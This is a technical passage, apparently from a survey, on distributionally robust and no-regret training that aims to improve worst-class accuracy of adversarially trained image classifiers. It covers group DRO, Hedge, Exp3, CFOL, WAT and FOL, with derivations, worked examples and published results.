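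of the optimum, where $R$, $G$ and $H$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound grows with the number of groups. Going from 10 groups to 100 multiplies the steps needed for the same guarantee by at least 100. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so for networks the proof is only a motivation for the algorithm.

Sagawa and colleagues also examine whether training once with well-chosen fixed weights could replace the game. In the convex case suitable weights always exist, but finding them amounts to solving the DRO problem. In the non-convex case they may not exist. In the paper's example, which has two data points and one parameter, the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimizing any fixed weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0. The same can happen with class weights, since a network's loss is also non-convex.

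### Both worst cases at once

The worst-class objective combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Let $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\mathcal{D}_y)$ contain every distribution that results from moving each image of class $y$ by at most $\epsilon$. The uncertainty set is then

$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{class}} = \Big\{\sum_{y=1}^K p_y\,\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_y : p\in\Delta_K,\; \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_y\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\mathcal{D}_y)\Big\}$$

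For a fixed model, the worst loss over this set is $\max_p \sum_y p_y L_y(\theta)$. Pethick and colleagues describe the corresponding attacker as choosing both the class and the perturbation.

Multiplying an image's loss by a positive class weight does not change which perturbation is worst for it, so training can attack the images first and set the weights afterwards. To adapt the group DRO algorithm, one treats each class as a group and attacks $x$ before computing the loss in step 2. A reweighted version of CFOL does essentially this. The table shows what each of the main objectives allows to vary.

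| Objective | Can images move by up to $\epsilon$? | Class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | Fixed |
| Adversarial training on the average loss | Yes | Fixed |
| Group DRO with classes as groups | No | Any |
| Worst-class objective | Yes | Any |
| FAAL and CODAT | Yes | Any within a limit |

### How classes differ from other groups

Defining groups by class instead of attribute leaves the formula unchanged, but it can change whether the groups conflict. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the best label at an input $x$ maximizes $\sum_g q_g P_g(x,y)$, the total weighted probability of seeing $x$ with label $y$. The effect of the weights on this label depends on the choice of groups.

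Suppose first that the groups depend only on something visible in the input, such as whether a photograph shows day or night. All examples at a given $x$ then belong to the same group. Changing that group's weight scales every label's total weight at $x$ by the same factor, so the best label stays the same. One model can therefore be optimal for every group, and any conflict between groups comes from a limited model class or limited data.

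A small example shows how a more flexible model can avoid the trade-off between average and worst-group error. Let classes A and B be normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of −3 and 1 by day and −1 and 3 by night. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that 95% of the data come from the day. The single threshold that minimizes average error is about −0.9, which gives an error of 2.3% by day and 23% by night. Group DRO moves the threshold to 0, where both errors are 8.0%. A model that can also use the time of day sets the threshold at −1 by day and 1 by night, which gives an error of 2.3% in both groups.

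When the groups are the classes, the model cannot adapt to the group in this way, because identifying the group is the task itself. Class weights act as a change of class prior, the assumed frequency of each class. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the densities of two classes, the best rule without an attack is to predict class 2 whenever

$$\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)} > \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

If an image is twice as likely to occur among cats as among dogs, the best label is cat when the classes have equal weight, but dog when dogs have three times the weight of cats. The same effect moved the threshold in the Gaussian example of the previous section. That example assumed exact knowledge of both distributions, so more data would not have helped.

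The trade-off requires some overlap between the classes. If every input belonged clearly to one class, a flexible enough model could classify all of them correctly whatever the weights. An attack makes overlap more likely, because two images of different classes that are less than $2\epsilon$ apart can both be moved to the same point, and no classifier can be right about both. Without such pairs, a perfectly flexible model would make no robust errors, and any remaining conflict would again come from the network or the amount of data. Under attack, the argument for visible attributes also requires that the attacker cannot turn an image from one group into an image from another. This holds for day and night, for example, since a change of 8/255 per pixel value will not turn a daytime image into a nighttime one.

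Waterbirds lies between the two cases because its groups combine a label with an attribute. One model can serve all four groups when the bird is clearly visible, but the group weights still affect the best guess when the bird is too blurred to identify.

Classes on the standard benchmarks are also equally large, unlike the groups of Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was low largely because some groups were rare. In a comparison with tuned regularization, sampling all groups at the same rate raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, and group DRO raised it to 91.4%. On a language task whose groups also differed in difficulty, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%. CIFAR-10 is already balanced, so equal sampling changes nothing. The class player has to find hard classes, and the gain is likely to be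 smaller than on Waterbirds if those classes are hard because they overlap with others.

### When reweighting examples changes nothing

The adversary can also reweight each example separately instead of reweighting groups. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) analyse this form of DRO in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, where the uncertainty set contains all distributions within a given f-divergence of the training distribution. They prove that, for classification, it can produce the same classifier as ERM.

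Their first theorem concerns the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correctly classified example and 1 for a misclassified one. The adversary shifts as much weight as the limit allows from correct examples to misclassified ones, and the amount it can shift depends only on the share of misclassified examples. With the Pearson (chi-squared) divergence and a radius of 0.5, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, which the theorem requires, it rises with the ordinary error, so both rank any two models in the same order. Once it reaches 100%, the adversary has put all its weight on mistakes, and the worst-case error no longer separates one model from another.

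The same reasoning applies under attack, because the model still classifies each attacked image either correctly or incorrectly. Guarding against an adversary who can reweight single images is therefore no reason to prefer a model with higher worst-class accuracy over one with higher average accuracy.

The results of Hu and colleagues need more assumptions or are weaker for the smooth losses that replace the zero-one loss in training. One theorem covers common losses, including cross-entropy, but assumes that the model can represent any function and that the true distribution is known. Under these assumptions, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. The theorem is about clean inputs and doesn't automatically extend to adversarial training, where the attacker links the labels at neighbouring inputs.

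Another theorem covers models of limited capacity, including neural networks, trained on finite data, but only when the model outputs a single number, as in two-class problems. Any point where DRO training can converge is also one where ERM could converge with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The DRO and ERM classifiers can differ in this case. However, the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, and in classification it gives no general protection against a shift in the data.

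These results do not apply to predefined groups, because all examples in a group share one weight. If the groups are classes, the adversary cannot raise the weight of the images a model gets wrong without also raising the weight of the images in the same class that it gets right. Suppose that one model has errors of 10% and 30% on two equally common classes, and another has 21% on both. The first has the lower average error, 20% against 21%, so it also does better against an adversary who reweights single examples. The second does better against an adversary who can reweight only whole classes, because its worst class error is 21% instead of 30%. Hu and colleagues recommend predefined groups for this reason, and the first grouping they suggest is by class label.

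They tested the idea with linear models on eight datasets, using no adversarial attacks and a KL divergence limit of 0.5. The table gives four of the results as percentage errors. "Shifted" is the error on the worst mixture of classes within that limit.

| Dataset | Ordinary: ERM | Ordinary: example weights | Ordinary: class weights | Shifted: ERM | Shifted: example weights | Shifted: class weights |
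|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Example weights gave a higher shifted error than ERM on five of the eight datasets. Class weights lowered the shifted error on seven datasets but also raised the ordinary error on seven. On Satimage, they raised the ordinary error by 7 points without lowering the shifted error. The increase in ordinary error from protecting the worst classes thus varies widely, even for linear models on clean data.

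### DRO in the work on class gaps

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, which introduced FAAL, derives the worst-class objective from the general DRO objective by treating classes as groups. It then cites Hu and colleagues as proof that applying DRO directly to robust training is overly pessimistic and often no better than adversarial training with ERM. It therefore limits the KL divergence of the class weights from equal weights.

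The citation does not support that step. Hu and colleagues proved their results for clean inputs and for weights on single examples, and they state that the theorems fail once the weights belong to groups. FAAL's derivation invokes the theorems when its uncertainty set already consists of mixtures of classes. A better reason to limit the weights is that a class with many wrong labels can receive all the weight without improving, as the previous section described. Another is the finding by Sagawa and colleagues, which the FAAL paper cites, that group DRO needs strong regularization in large networks.

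FAAL's explanation of the class gap has a similar problem, because it assumes that adversarial perturbations cause an unknown shift in the class distribution. Perturbing an image doesn't change its label, so the class proportions stay the same, and the CIFAR-10 test set is as balanced as the training set. The perturbations instead change how difficult each class is. Class weights therefore have to be justified by an attacker who can choose the class, or by a decision to prioritize the weakest class, because the benchmark contains no shift in the class distribution.

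The paper also describes FAAL as the first attempt, to its authors' knowledge, to address robust fairness through DRO, but Pethick and colleagues had made the connection a year earlier. They presented worst-class accuracy as a reweighting of the data that puts all the weight on one class, wrote CFOL as a DRO problem over the class risks, and compared its uncertainty set with that of conditional value at risk (CVaR). The FAAL paper's survey of earlier methods includes WAT but omits CFOL. FAAL's new element was the KL limit on the class weights in adversarial training. Zhi and colleagues later built CODAT on the same principle with a different limit.

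## No-regret learning over class weights

CFOL and WAT adjust the class weights a little after each round of training, using algorithms from the theory of repeated games. The theory guarantees a good worst-class result when its premises hold, but neural networks satisfy only some of them.

### The repeated game and regret

The game between the class player and the model player lasts $T$ rounds. In round $t$ they choose weights $p^t$ and parameters $\theta^t$, and the payoff is the weighted loss

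$$p^t\cdot L(\theta^t) = \sum_{y=1}^K p^t_y\,L_y(\theta^t)$$

The class player gains what the model player loses, so the game is zero-sum. We assume for now that all losses lie between 0 and 1, as error rates do.

Freund and Schapire (1996) give three reasons in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* to learn such a game by playing it repeatedly instead of solving it once: the payoffs may be unknown, the game may be too large for linear programming, and the opponent may not be trying to do as much damage as possible. The first two apply to adversarial training, because nobody can list every setting of a network's parameters and the class losses each one produces.

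Regret compares a player's total payoff with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, leaving the opponent's moves as they were. For the two players it is

$$R_{\text{class}} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^T L_y(\theta^t) - \sum_{t=1}^T p^t\cdot L(\theta^t), \qquad R_{\text{model}} = \sum_{t=1}^T p^t\cdot L(\theta^t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T p^t\cdot L(\theta)$$

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

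Putting all the weight on whichever class has done worst so far is not a no-regret rule. Suppose the model player can reduce the loss of either of two classes to 0, but only by letting the other's loss rise to 1. If the model player always does this for the class that has the weight, the class player's payoff is 0 in every round. The two losses add up to 1, so always weighting one of the classes would have earned the class player at least $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. Equal weights would have earned $T/2$ as well.

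### Hedge

Hedge avoids this trap by spreading the weight. As in the group DRO algorithm, the weights grow exponentially with the accumulated losses:

$$p^{t+1}_y = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t} L_y(\theta^s)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^K \exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t} L_k(\theta^s)\big)}$$

The step size $\eta$ is positive. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) states the rule for a player who minimizes costs, with a minus sign in the exponent, and treats gains as negative costs. The class player maximizes losses, so the exponent here has a plus sign; a minus sign would shift weight to the easiest classes.

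The table follows three rounds for cats, dogs and cars, in that order, with $\eta = 1$ and made-up losses.

| Round | Weights | Losses | Payoff | Accumulated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.56 | 1.4, 1.2, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.53 | 2.0, 1.7, 0.9 |

After round 1 the exponentials are $e^{0.8} = 2.23$, $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. Dividing each by their sum, 5.10, gives the weights for round 2. Dogs have the highest loss in that round, but cats keep the largest weight in round 3 because their accumulated loss is still the highest. The weights for a fourth round would be 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The class player earned 1.59 in total and would have earned 2.0 by always choosing cats, so the regret is 0.41.

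A short argument limits the regret over many rounds. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the exponentials at the start of round $t$, so that $W_1 = K$. For $0 \le z \le 1$ we have $e^z \le 1+z+z^2$, and $1+z \le e^z$ always holds. With $\eta \le 1$, therefore,

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_y p^t_y\,e^{\eta L_y(\theta^t)} \le 1 + \eta\,p^t\cdot L(\theta^t) + \eta^2 \le \exp\big(\eta\,p^t\cdot L(\theta^t) + \eta^2\big)$$

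Multiplying these ratios over all rounds gives an upper limit on $W_{T+1}$. The sum is also at least as large as the exponential of any single class, $\exp(\eta\sum_t L_y(\theta^t))$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ yields

$$R_{\text{class}} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta T, \qquad\text{which is } 2\sqrt{T\ln K} \text{ for } \eta = \sqrt{\ln K/T}$$

After 10,000 rounds, the average regret is at most 0.030 per round with ten classes and 0.043 with a hundred. The bound is useless for a game as short as the one in the table because it exceeds the largest possible payoff. However, it holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, even if the opponent sees the weights before moving.

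### Why average play approaches the value of the game

Write $\bar v$ for the average payoff per round and $\bar p$ for the average of the class weights. Dividing the two definitions of regret by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$\max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T L_y(\theta^t) = \bar v + \frac{R_{\text{class}}}{T}, \qquad \min_\theta\, \bar p\cdot L(\theta) = \bar v - \frac{R_{\text{model}}}{T}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $\bar v$:

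$$\max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T L_y(\theta^t) \;-\; \min_\theta\, \bar p\cdot L(\theta) \;=\; \frac{R_{\text{class}} + R_{\text{model}}}{T}$$

The first term is the worst-class risk of a mixture, a randomized model that draws from the $T$ past models. The second is the lowest risk any model can reach under the average class weights.

The value of the game is the lowest worst-class risk of any mixture of models. It lies between these two terms, which are the same upper and lower bounds on the worst-class optimum as before. The lower bound also holds for mixtures, because no mixture has a lower weighted risk than the best single model. If both players' average regrets go to zero, the two terms converge to the value of the game. The mixture of past models is then nearly optimal, and the average weights are nearly least favourable.

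Freund and Schapire proved a version in which one player uses multiplicative weights and the other answers each move with a best response. Their proof also gives von Neumann's minmax theorem, that the value of a finite zero-sum game with randomized moves doesn't depend on who moves first. In adversarial training, the best response is the model with the lowest weighted loss for the current class weights. A model player who always chooses it has a regret of zero or less, since no fixed model has a lower loss in any round, so the remaining error is the class player's average regret.

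Arora and colleagues calculate that coming within $\epsilon$ of the game's value requires about $4\ln K/\epsilon^2$ best responses, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and an error of 0.05, that is roughly 3,700 best responses, each of which would be a complete training run for a neural network.

### Learning from one class at a time

Hedge also needs the loss of every class in every round. As Pethick and colleagues point out, computing these losses exactly takes a full pass over the training data, and adversarial training would have to attack every image in that pass. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes this full-information game, in which the player learns the payoff of every option, from a partial-information game, in which the player learns only the payoff of the option it chose. Partial information of this kind is usually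 called bandit feedback, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. A class player with bandit feedback draws one class $y^t$ from $p^t$, the model trains on an image of that class, and the player learns only the loss on that image.

The Exp3 algorithm, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) analyse in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, fills in the missing losses with estimates and runs Hedge on them. Let $\ell^t$ be the loss under attack on an image drawn uniformly from class $y^t$. The importance-weighted estimate is

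$$\tilde L^t_y = \begin{cases} \ell^t / p^t_y & \text{if } y = y^t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It is unbiased. Given everything that happened before round $t$, class $y$ comes up with probability $p^t_y$, and in that case the expected loss on the image is $L_y(\theta^t)$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde L^t_y\big] = p^t_y\cdot\frac{L_y(\theta^t)}{p^t_y} + (1-p^t_y)\cdot 0 = L_y(\theta^t)$$

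Dividing by the probability compensates for the rounds in which the class did not appear, but makes the estimate noisy. Suppose every image in a class has a loss of 0.6. If the class has probability 0.2, the estimate is 3 in one round out of five and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the probability is 0.01, the estimate is 60 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 6. A single estimate of 60 could shift nearly all the weight to that class.

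Exp3 therefore draws the class from a blend of the Hedge weights, written $q^t$, and equal weights:

$$p^t_y = (1-\gamma)\,q^t_y + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

No probability can now fall below $\gamma/K$, so no estimate can exceed $K/\gamma$. The variance is also at most $K/\gamma$, because it is bounded by $\mathbb{E}[(\tilde L^t_y)^2] \le 1/p^t_y \le K/\gamma$. With ten classes and $\gamma = 0.5$, every class has a probability of at least 5% and no estimate exceeds 20. The cap on the estimates also allows the proof for Hedge to apply, which requires $\eta$ times the loss to be at most 1. Auer and colleagues set $\eta = \gamma/K$, so the largest possible product is exactly 1.

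Exploration also helps during training. A class that the model has learned loses most of its weight, and without the uniform part the class player might take a long time to detect a drop in the model's performance on that class.

With $\gamma$ tuned to the number of rounds, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. This improves on the 1995 paper, whose bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, and no algorithm with bandit feedback can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$. After 10,000 rounds, the average regret of Exp3 is at most 0.13 with ten classes and 0.56 with a hundred. Hedge's bound with ten classes is 0.03, and Exp3 needs about 17 times as many rounds to match it. However, each round of Exp3 needs one attacked image instead of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

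The 2002 bound assumes that payoffs are fixed before play begins, but a model's losses depend on the classes it has already trained on. The 1995 analysis covers opponents who react to earlier choices, and the 2002 paper extends its own results to repeated games.

### Testing the premises on neural networks

The class player's guarantee holds up best because it does not depend on how the model trains. The worst class's average loss over the rounds is at most the average weighted loss plus $R_{\text{class}}/T$. Pethick and colleagues train for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, or roughly 78,000 updates on CIFAR-10. With one draw per update and a well-tuned $\gamma$, Exp3's expected average regret would be at most 0.045 with ten classes and 0.20 with a hundred.

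This guarantee requires payoffs with a known upper limit, which the zero-one loss has but cross-entropy does not. A limit of $B$ instead of 1 multiplies the regret bound by $B$. The payoffs also come from the training attack, so the guarantee does not cover perturbations that this attack misses. If the two players use different losses, as in CFOL, the two equations for average play contain different values of $\bar v$, which no longer cancel, so the convergence argument fails.

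The model player's regret is the larger problem. For a convex loss with bounded gradients, gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$. Without convexity, it can settle in a region of high loss. Suppose the weighted loss stays at 0.6 when other parameters would have given 0.4 under the same weights. The model player's regret then grows by 0.2 every round, and the 0.2 stays in the bound however long training runs.

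The no-regret guarantee would not need convexity if the network played a best response to the class weights, but a gradient step is not a best response. It changes the parameters slightly, using one batch, and the class weights change again before the next step. WAT keeps the class weights fixed for an epoch, which gives the network more time to adapt to them, but this still falls well short of minimizing the weighted loss.

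Even if both players had vanishing regret, the guarantee would cover the mixture of past models, while researchers normally evaluate one network. For example, consider a game with only two available models. Model A has errors of 10% and 50% on two classes, and model B has errors of 50% and 10%. An equal mixture has an expected error of 30% on each class, which is the value of the game. When the class player uses Hedge and the model player best-responds, weight builds up on the second class after A and on the first after B, so the model player keeps returning to both models. The mixture's worst-class error approaches 30%, but the last model's is always 50%.

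This difficulty disappears when the losses and the parameter set are convex. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average of the parameters is at most the average of the losses, so a single averaged model does at least as well as the mixture. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a bad one. CFOL's theorem therefore applies to an ensemble of past models.

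### An approximate oracle instead of a best response

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, repair part of the argument by putting all the difficulty of non-convex training into one assumption. They suppose that an oracle, in practice a training procedure, can take any class weights $p$ and return a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$p\cdot L(\hat\theta) \le \alpha\,\min_\theta\, p\cdot L(\theta)$$

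An exact best response has $\alpha = 1$, and worse training procedures have larger values. The algorithm alternates between a Hedge update, again with a plus sign in the exponent, and a call to the oracle. After $T$ rounds, it returns the uniform mixture of the $T$ models.

Let $\tau$ be the lowest worst-class loss of any single model. The model that achieves $\tau$ has a weighted loss of at most $\tau$ under every set of weights, so each call to the oracle returns a model with a weighted loss of at most $\alpha\tau$. Adding the class player's average regret gives their theorem:

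$$\max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T L_y(\theta^t) \le \alpha\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}$$

The proof doesn't require convexity, but the guarantee weakens as $\alpha$ grows. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1.2, the mixture's worst-class loss is at most 0.6 in the long run. If $\tau$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 1.4, the bound is 0.98, which rules out almost nothing. Chen and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent on the weighted data is such an oracle for neural networks, but they acknowledge that they have no guarantee of this. The method also needs many oracle calls, about 1,800 to reduce the second term to 0.05 for ten classes.

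The mixture also can't always be turned into a single model. The paper proves that finding a good single solution is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle and a modest number of loss functions. This rules out an efficient general method unless P = NP, but the proof uses a problem about choosing sets, so it doesn't show that the task is hard for image classifiers.

An ensemble that averages the predicted probabilities of all $T$ networks is a deterministic alternative. Cross-entropy is convex in these probabilities, so the ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of its members. This bound also holds under adversarial attack, because an attacker must use one perturbation against the whole ensemble, whereas the average loss allows a separate one for each member. It can fail for error counts. In a two-class problem, suppose two of three networks give the true label a probability of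 51% and the third gives it 0%. Only one network in three is wrong, but the ensemble's average is 34%, so the ensemble is wrong too. Cross-entropy would also need a known upper limit for the theorem to apply.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, without an adversarial attack. They weighted corruptions, such as patterned backgrounds and shrinking, instead of classes. Each round trained a network with one hidden layer for 500 gradient steps. On all four sets of corruptions, adaptive weights gave a clearly lower loss on the hardest corruption than fixed equal weights. After 50 rounds with the better of two versions of the method, the mean loss on the hardest corruption was between 1.25 and 1.31 for a network drawn at random and between 0.19 and 0.34 for the ensemble of all 50. The ensemble's further improvement comes from averaging the predictions,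 so its low loss does not measure the effect of the adaptive weights.

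## Two no-regret algorithms: CFOL and WAT

CFOL runs Exp3 over the classes and adjusts the class weights with every batch. WAT runs Hedge and adjusts them once per epoch, using losses on a separate set of images. Each method raised accuracy on the weakest class by about 8 points under AutoAttack. Both have convergence theorems, but neither explains the improvement.

### The CFOL training loop

Pethick and colleagues give every class a score $w_y$, which starts at zero, so the class weights $p_y$ start out equal. Each training step then has five parts:

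1. Draw a class $y^t$ from the weights $p^t$, and draw an image uniformly at random from the training images of that class.
2. Attack the image with PGD.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss on the attacked image.
4. Let $\ell^t$ be 1 if the model misclassified the attacked image before this update and 0 otherwise. Add $\eta\,\ell^t/p^t_{y^t}$ to the score of class $y^t$ and leave the other scores alone.
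5. Compute the Hedge weights $q_y = \exp(w_y)/\sum_k \exp(w_k)$ and blend them with equal weights: $p_y = \gamma/K + (1-\gamma)\,q_y$.

In practice, each step draws a batch of 128 images. The class player reuses the model's predictions on the attacked images, so it needs no extra attacks. It also computes one exponential per class, which takes almost no time compared with a pass through the network.

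Pethick and colleagues set $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\eta = 2\times10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-10. Suppose cats are drawn with probability 0.2 and the model misclassifies an attacked cat. The estimated loss is $1/0.2 = 5$, and the score for cats rises by only $5\eta = 0.00001$, so the weights move slowly. If every image counts as one draw and two classes differ by 10 points in training error under attack, the ratio of their Hedge weights grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 5 million draws, or 100 epochs.

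The fourth step above adds the estimated loss to the score, whereas the published pseudocode subtracts it. With a minus sign, the harder of those two classes would lose weight by the same factor of 2.7, and training would drift towards the easiest classes. The minus sign must be a misprint, because the paper's appendix calls the losses "rewards" and bounds the regret of a player who maximizes them, and a plot of the learned weights shows that CFOL samples the hardest classes most often. The usage example in *Class focused online learning (CFOL)*, the code that Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher released with their 2023 paper, is consistent with either sign, since it passes the step size times the 0–1 error to a class sampler that could add or subtract it.

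The blend with equal weights also changes the objective. With ten classes and $\gamma = 1/2$, every class weight lies between 5% and 55%, and the highest loss the class player can reach is

$$\max_p \sum_{y} p_y L_y = \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{y} L_y + (1-\gamma)\max_y L_y$$

CFOL's objective is therefore an equal blend of the average risk and the worst-class risk. The blend does not always change the solution. In the two-class Gaussian example, the class weights can range from 0.25 to 0.75, which includes the least-favourable weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so the best threshold is still $-0.5$. The blend matters more with ten classes, because a class that would have no weight at the worst-class optimum still receives 5% of the training images. Six easy classes would together receive at least 30%.

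### Sampling or reweighting

Instead of drawing hard classes more often, one can draw all classes equally often and multiply each gradient by $K p_y$. The expected update is the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta L_y\big] = \sum_{y} p_y \nabla_\theta L_y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} K p_y \nabla_\theta L_y = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{unif}}\big[K p_y \nabla_\theta L_y\big]$$

Each class now has probability $1/K$ of being drawn, so the class player's unbiased estimate for the drawn class also changes, from $\ell^t/p^t_y$ to $K\ell^t$.

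These two changes give the group DRO update of Sagawa and colleagues, with classes as groups and an attack applied before the loss is computed. The factors of $K$ only rescale the two step sizes. CFOL still differs from group DRO because it blends its class weights with equal weights and uses the 0–1 error for the class player, where group DRO uses the training loss.

The two versions are equal in expectation but not interchangeable. If cats have a weight of 0.3, sampling puts about 38 cats in a batch of 128, while reweighting uses about 13 cats and counts each three times. The gradient for cats is noisier under reweighting because it is based on fewer images. For an easy class with a weight of 0.05, sampling uses about 6 images and reweighting uses about 13 at half weight, so the gradient is noisier under sampling. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals by their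 mean and variance over the batch, also operates on a different mix of classes in each version. Pethick and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only in expectation and depends on the model's update rule.

The released code supports both versions. On CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, the reweighted version reached 31.0% accuracy on the worst class and 49.6% on average, while the sampling version reached 32.0% and 50.1%.

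### FOL, the method that reweights single examples

CFOL adapts focused online learning (FOL), an algorithm from *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) designed to minimize the largest loss on any single training example. FOL has one weight for each of the $m$ examples instead of one for each class. It draws half its examples uniformly and half according to the weights, which grow exponentially with the estimated losses. The weights are stored in a binary tree, so sampling and updating take time proportional to $\log m$. The paper's pseudocode correctly raises the weight of an example with a high loss, but a formula in the text has the same sign error as CFOL's formula.

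The guarantee for FOL requires the model player to have a mistake bound $C$, meaning that its total loss over $T$ rounds is at most $C$ for every sequence of examples. The standard example is the perceptron, which adjusts a linear classifier after each mistake. If some vector $w^*$ separates two classes with a margin of 1, the perceptron makes at most $\|w^*\|^2 \max_i \|x_i\|^2$ mistakes, however long the sequence. The average loss is then at most $C/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

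FOL's theorem assumes that $C/T \le \epsilon/8$ and that $T$ is at least of order $m\ln(m/\delta)/\epsilon$. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an ensemble of about $\ln(m/\delta)/\epsilon$ past models has an average loss of at most $\epsilon$ on every training example. If the loss is 0–1 and $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, more than half the ensemble classifies each example correctly, so a majority vote makes no mistakes on the training set. With the perceptron, FOL needs on the order of $m + C$ steps to reach this point, up to logarithmic factors, while ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about $mC$.

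Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested FOL on face detection. To suit the theory, they made sure that a network with no training errors existed. They trained a small convolutional network on image crops, discarded every crop it got wrong, and compared the methods on the rest. FOL reached zero training error after 30 epochs, while ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000. Test error was 0.14% for FOL and 0.35% for ordinary training. FOL did better because it finds the few examples that can still improve the model, which uniform sampling mostly misses. At an error rate of 0.13%, only one example in 769 is of this kind.

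In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, about half the test images are misclassified under attack, so informative examples aren't scarce. FOL would also have to learn 50,000 weights from roughly 200 draws per image over all of training, whereas CFOL has ten weights and thousands of draws per class in every epoch. Example weights also don't specifically favour the weak class, which is the problem Hu and colleagues described. When Pethick and colleagues added adversarial attacks to FOL, worst-class accuracy was 23.7%, almost the same as the 23.5% from ordinary adversarial training.

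### CFOL's theorem

Pethick and colleagues adapt the FOL proof to classes. Their Assumption 1 is a mistake bound: for every sequence of classes and of images from those classes, the model's total loss under attack over $T$ rounds is at most $C'$. They set $C = \max\{K\ln K,\, C'\}$. In Theorem 1, all losses lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K/(4KC)}$. Let $\hat L_y$ be the mean loss under attack on the training images of class $y$, and draw $n$ models uniformly at random from the $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

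$$\max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat L_y(\theta^{t_j}) \le \frac{6C}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{4K\ln(2K/\delta)}{T}} + \frac{(1+2K)\ln(2K/\delta)}{3T} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{3n}$$

The second and third terms come from noise in the class player's estimates. With ten classes, 78,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, they add up to about 0.06. The last two terms come from drawing only $n$ models. Their sum is below 0.1 with about 1,300 models and 7.5 with one. Pethick and colleagues remark that one model is enough in practice, but this is an experimental finding, not part of the theorem.

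The theorem is useful only if its first term, $6C/T$, is small. If the model misclassifies about half of the attacked images it trains on, $C$ is at least about $T/2$ and $6C/T$ is at least about 3. The bound is then uninformative, since no loss can exceed 1. The term drops below 1 only if $C < T/6$, which requires the model to classify more than five in six attacked images correctly, averaged over all of training, for any sequence of classes. Longer training doesn't help if the error rate levels off, because $C$ then grows in proportion to $T$. The paper acknowledges that $C'$ is usually some fraction of the number of iterations, but its claimed rate, of order $C + K$ up to logarithmic factors, is attractive only when $C$ stays small.

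Taken literally, the assumption is even harder to satisfy. The parameters in round $t$ depend only on earlier rounds, so one can build a sequence by choosing, in each round, a training image that the current model misclassifies under attack. If such an image always exists, the model's loss on this sequence is 1 in every round, $C$ equals $T$, and the first term is 6. The mistake bound is therefore useful only if, in most rounds, the network classifies every training image correctly under attack.

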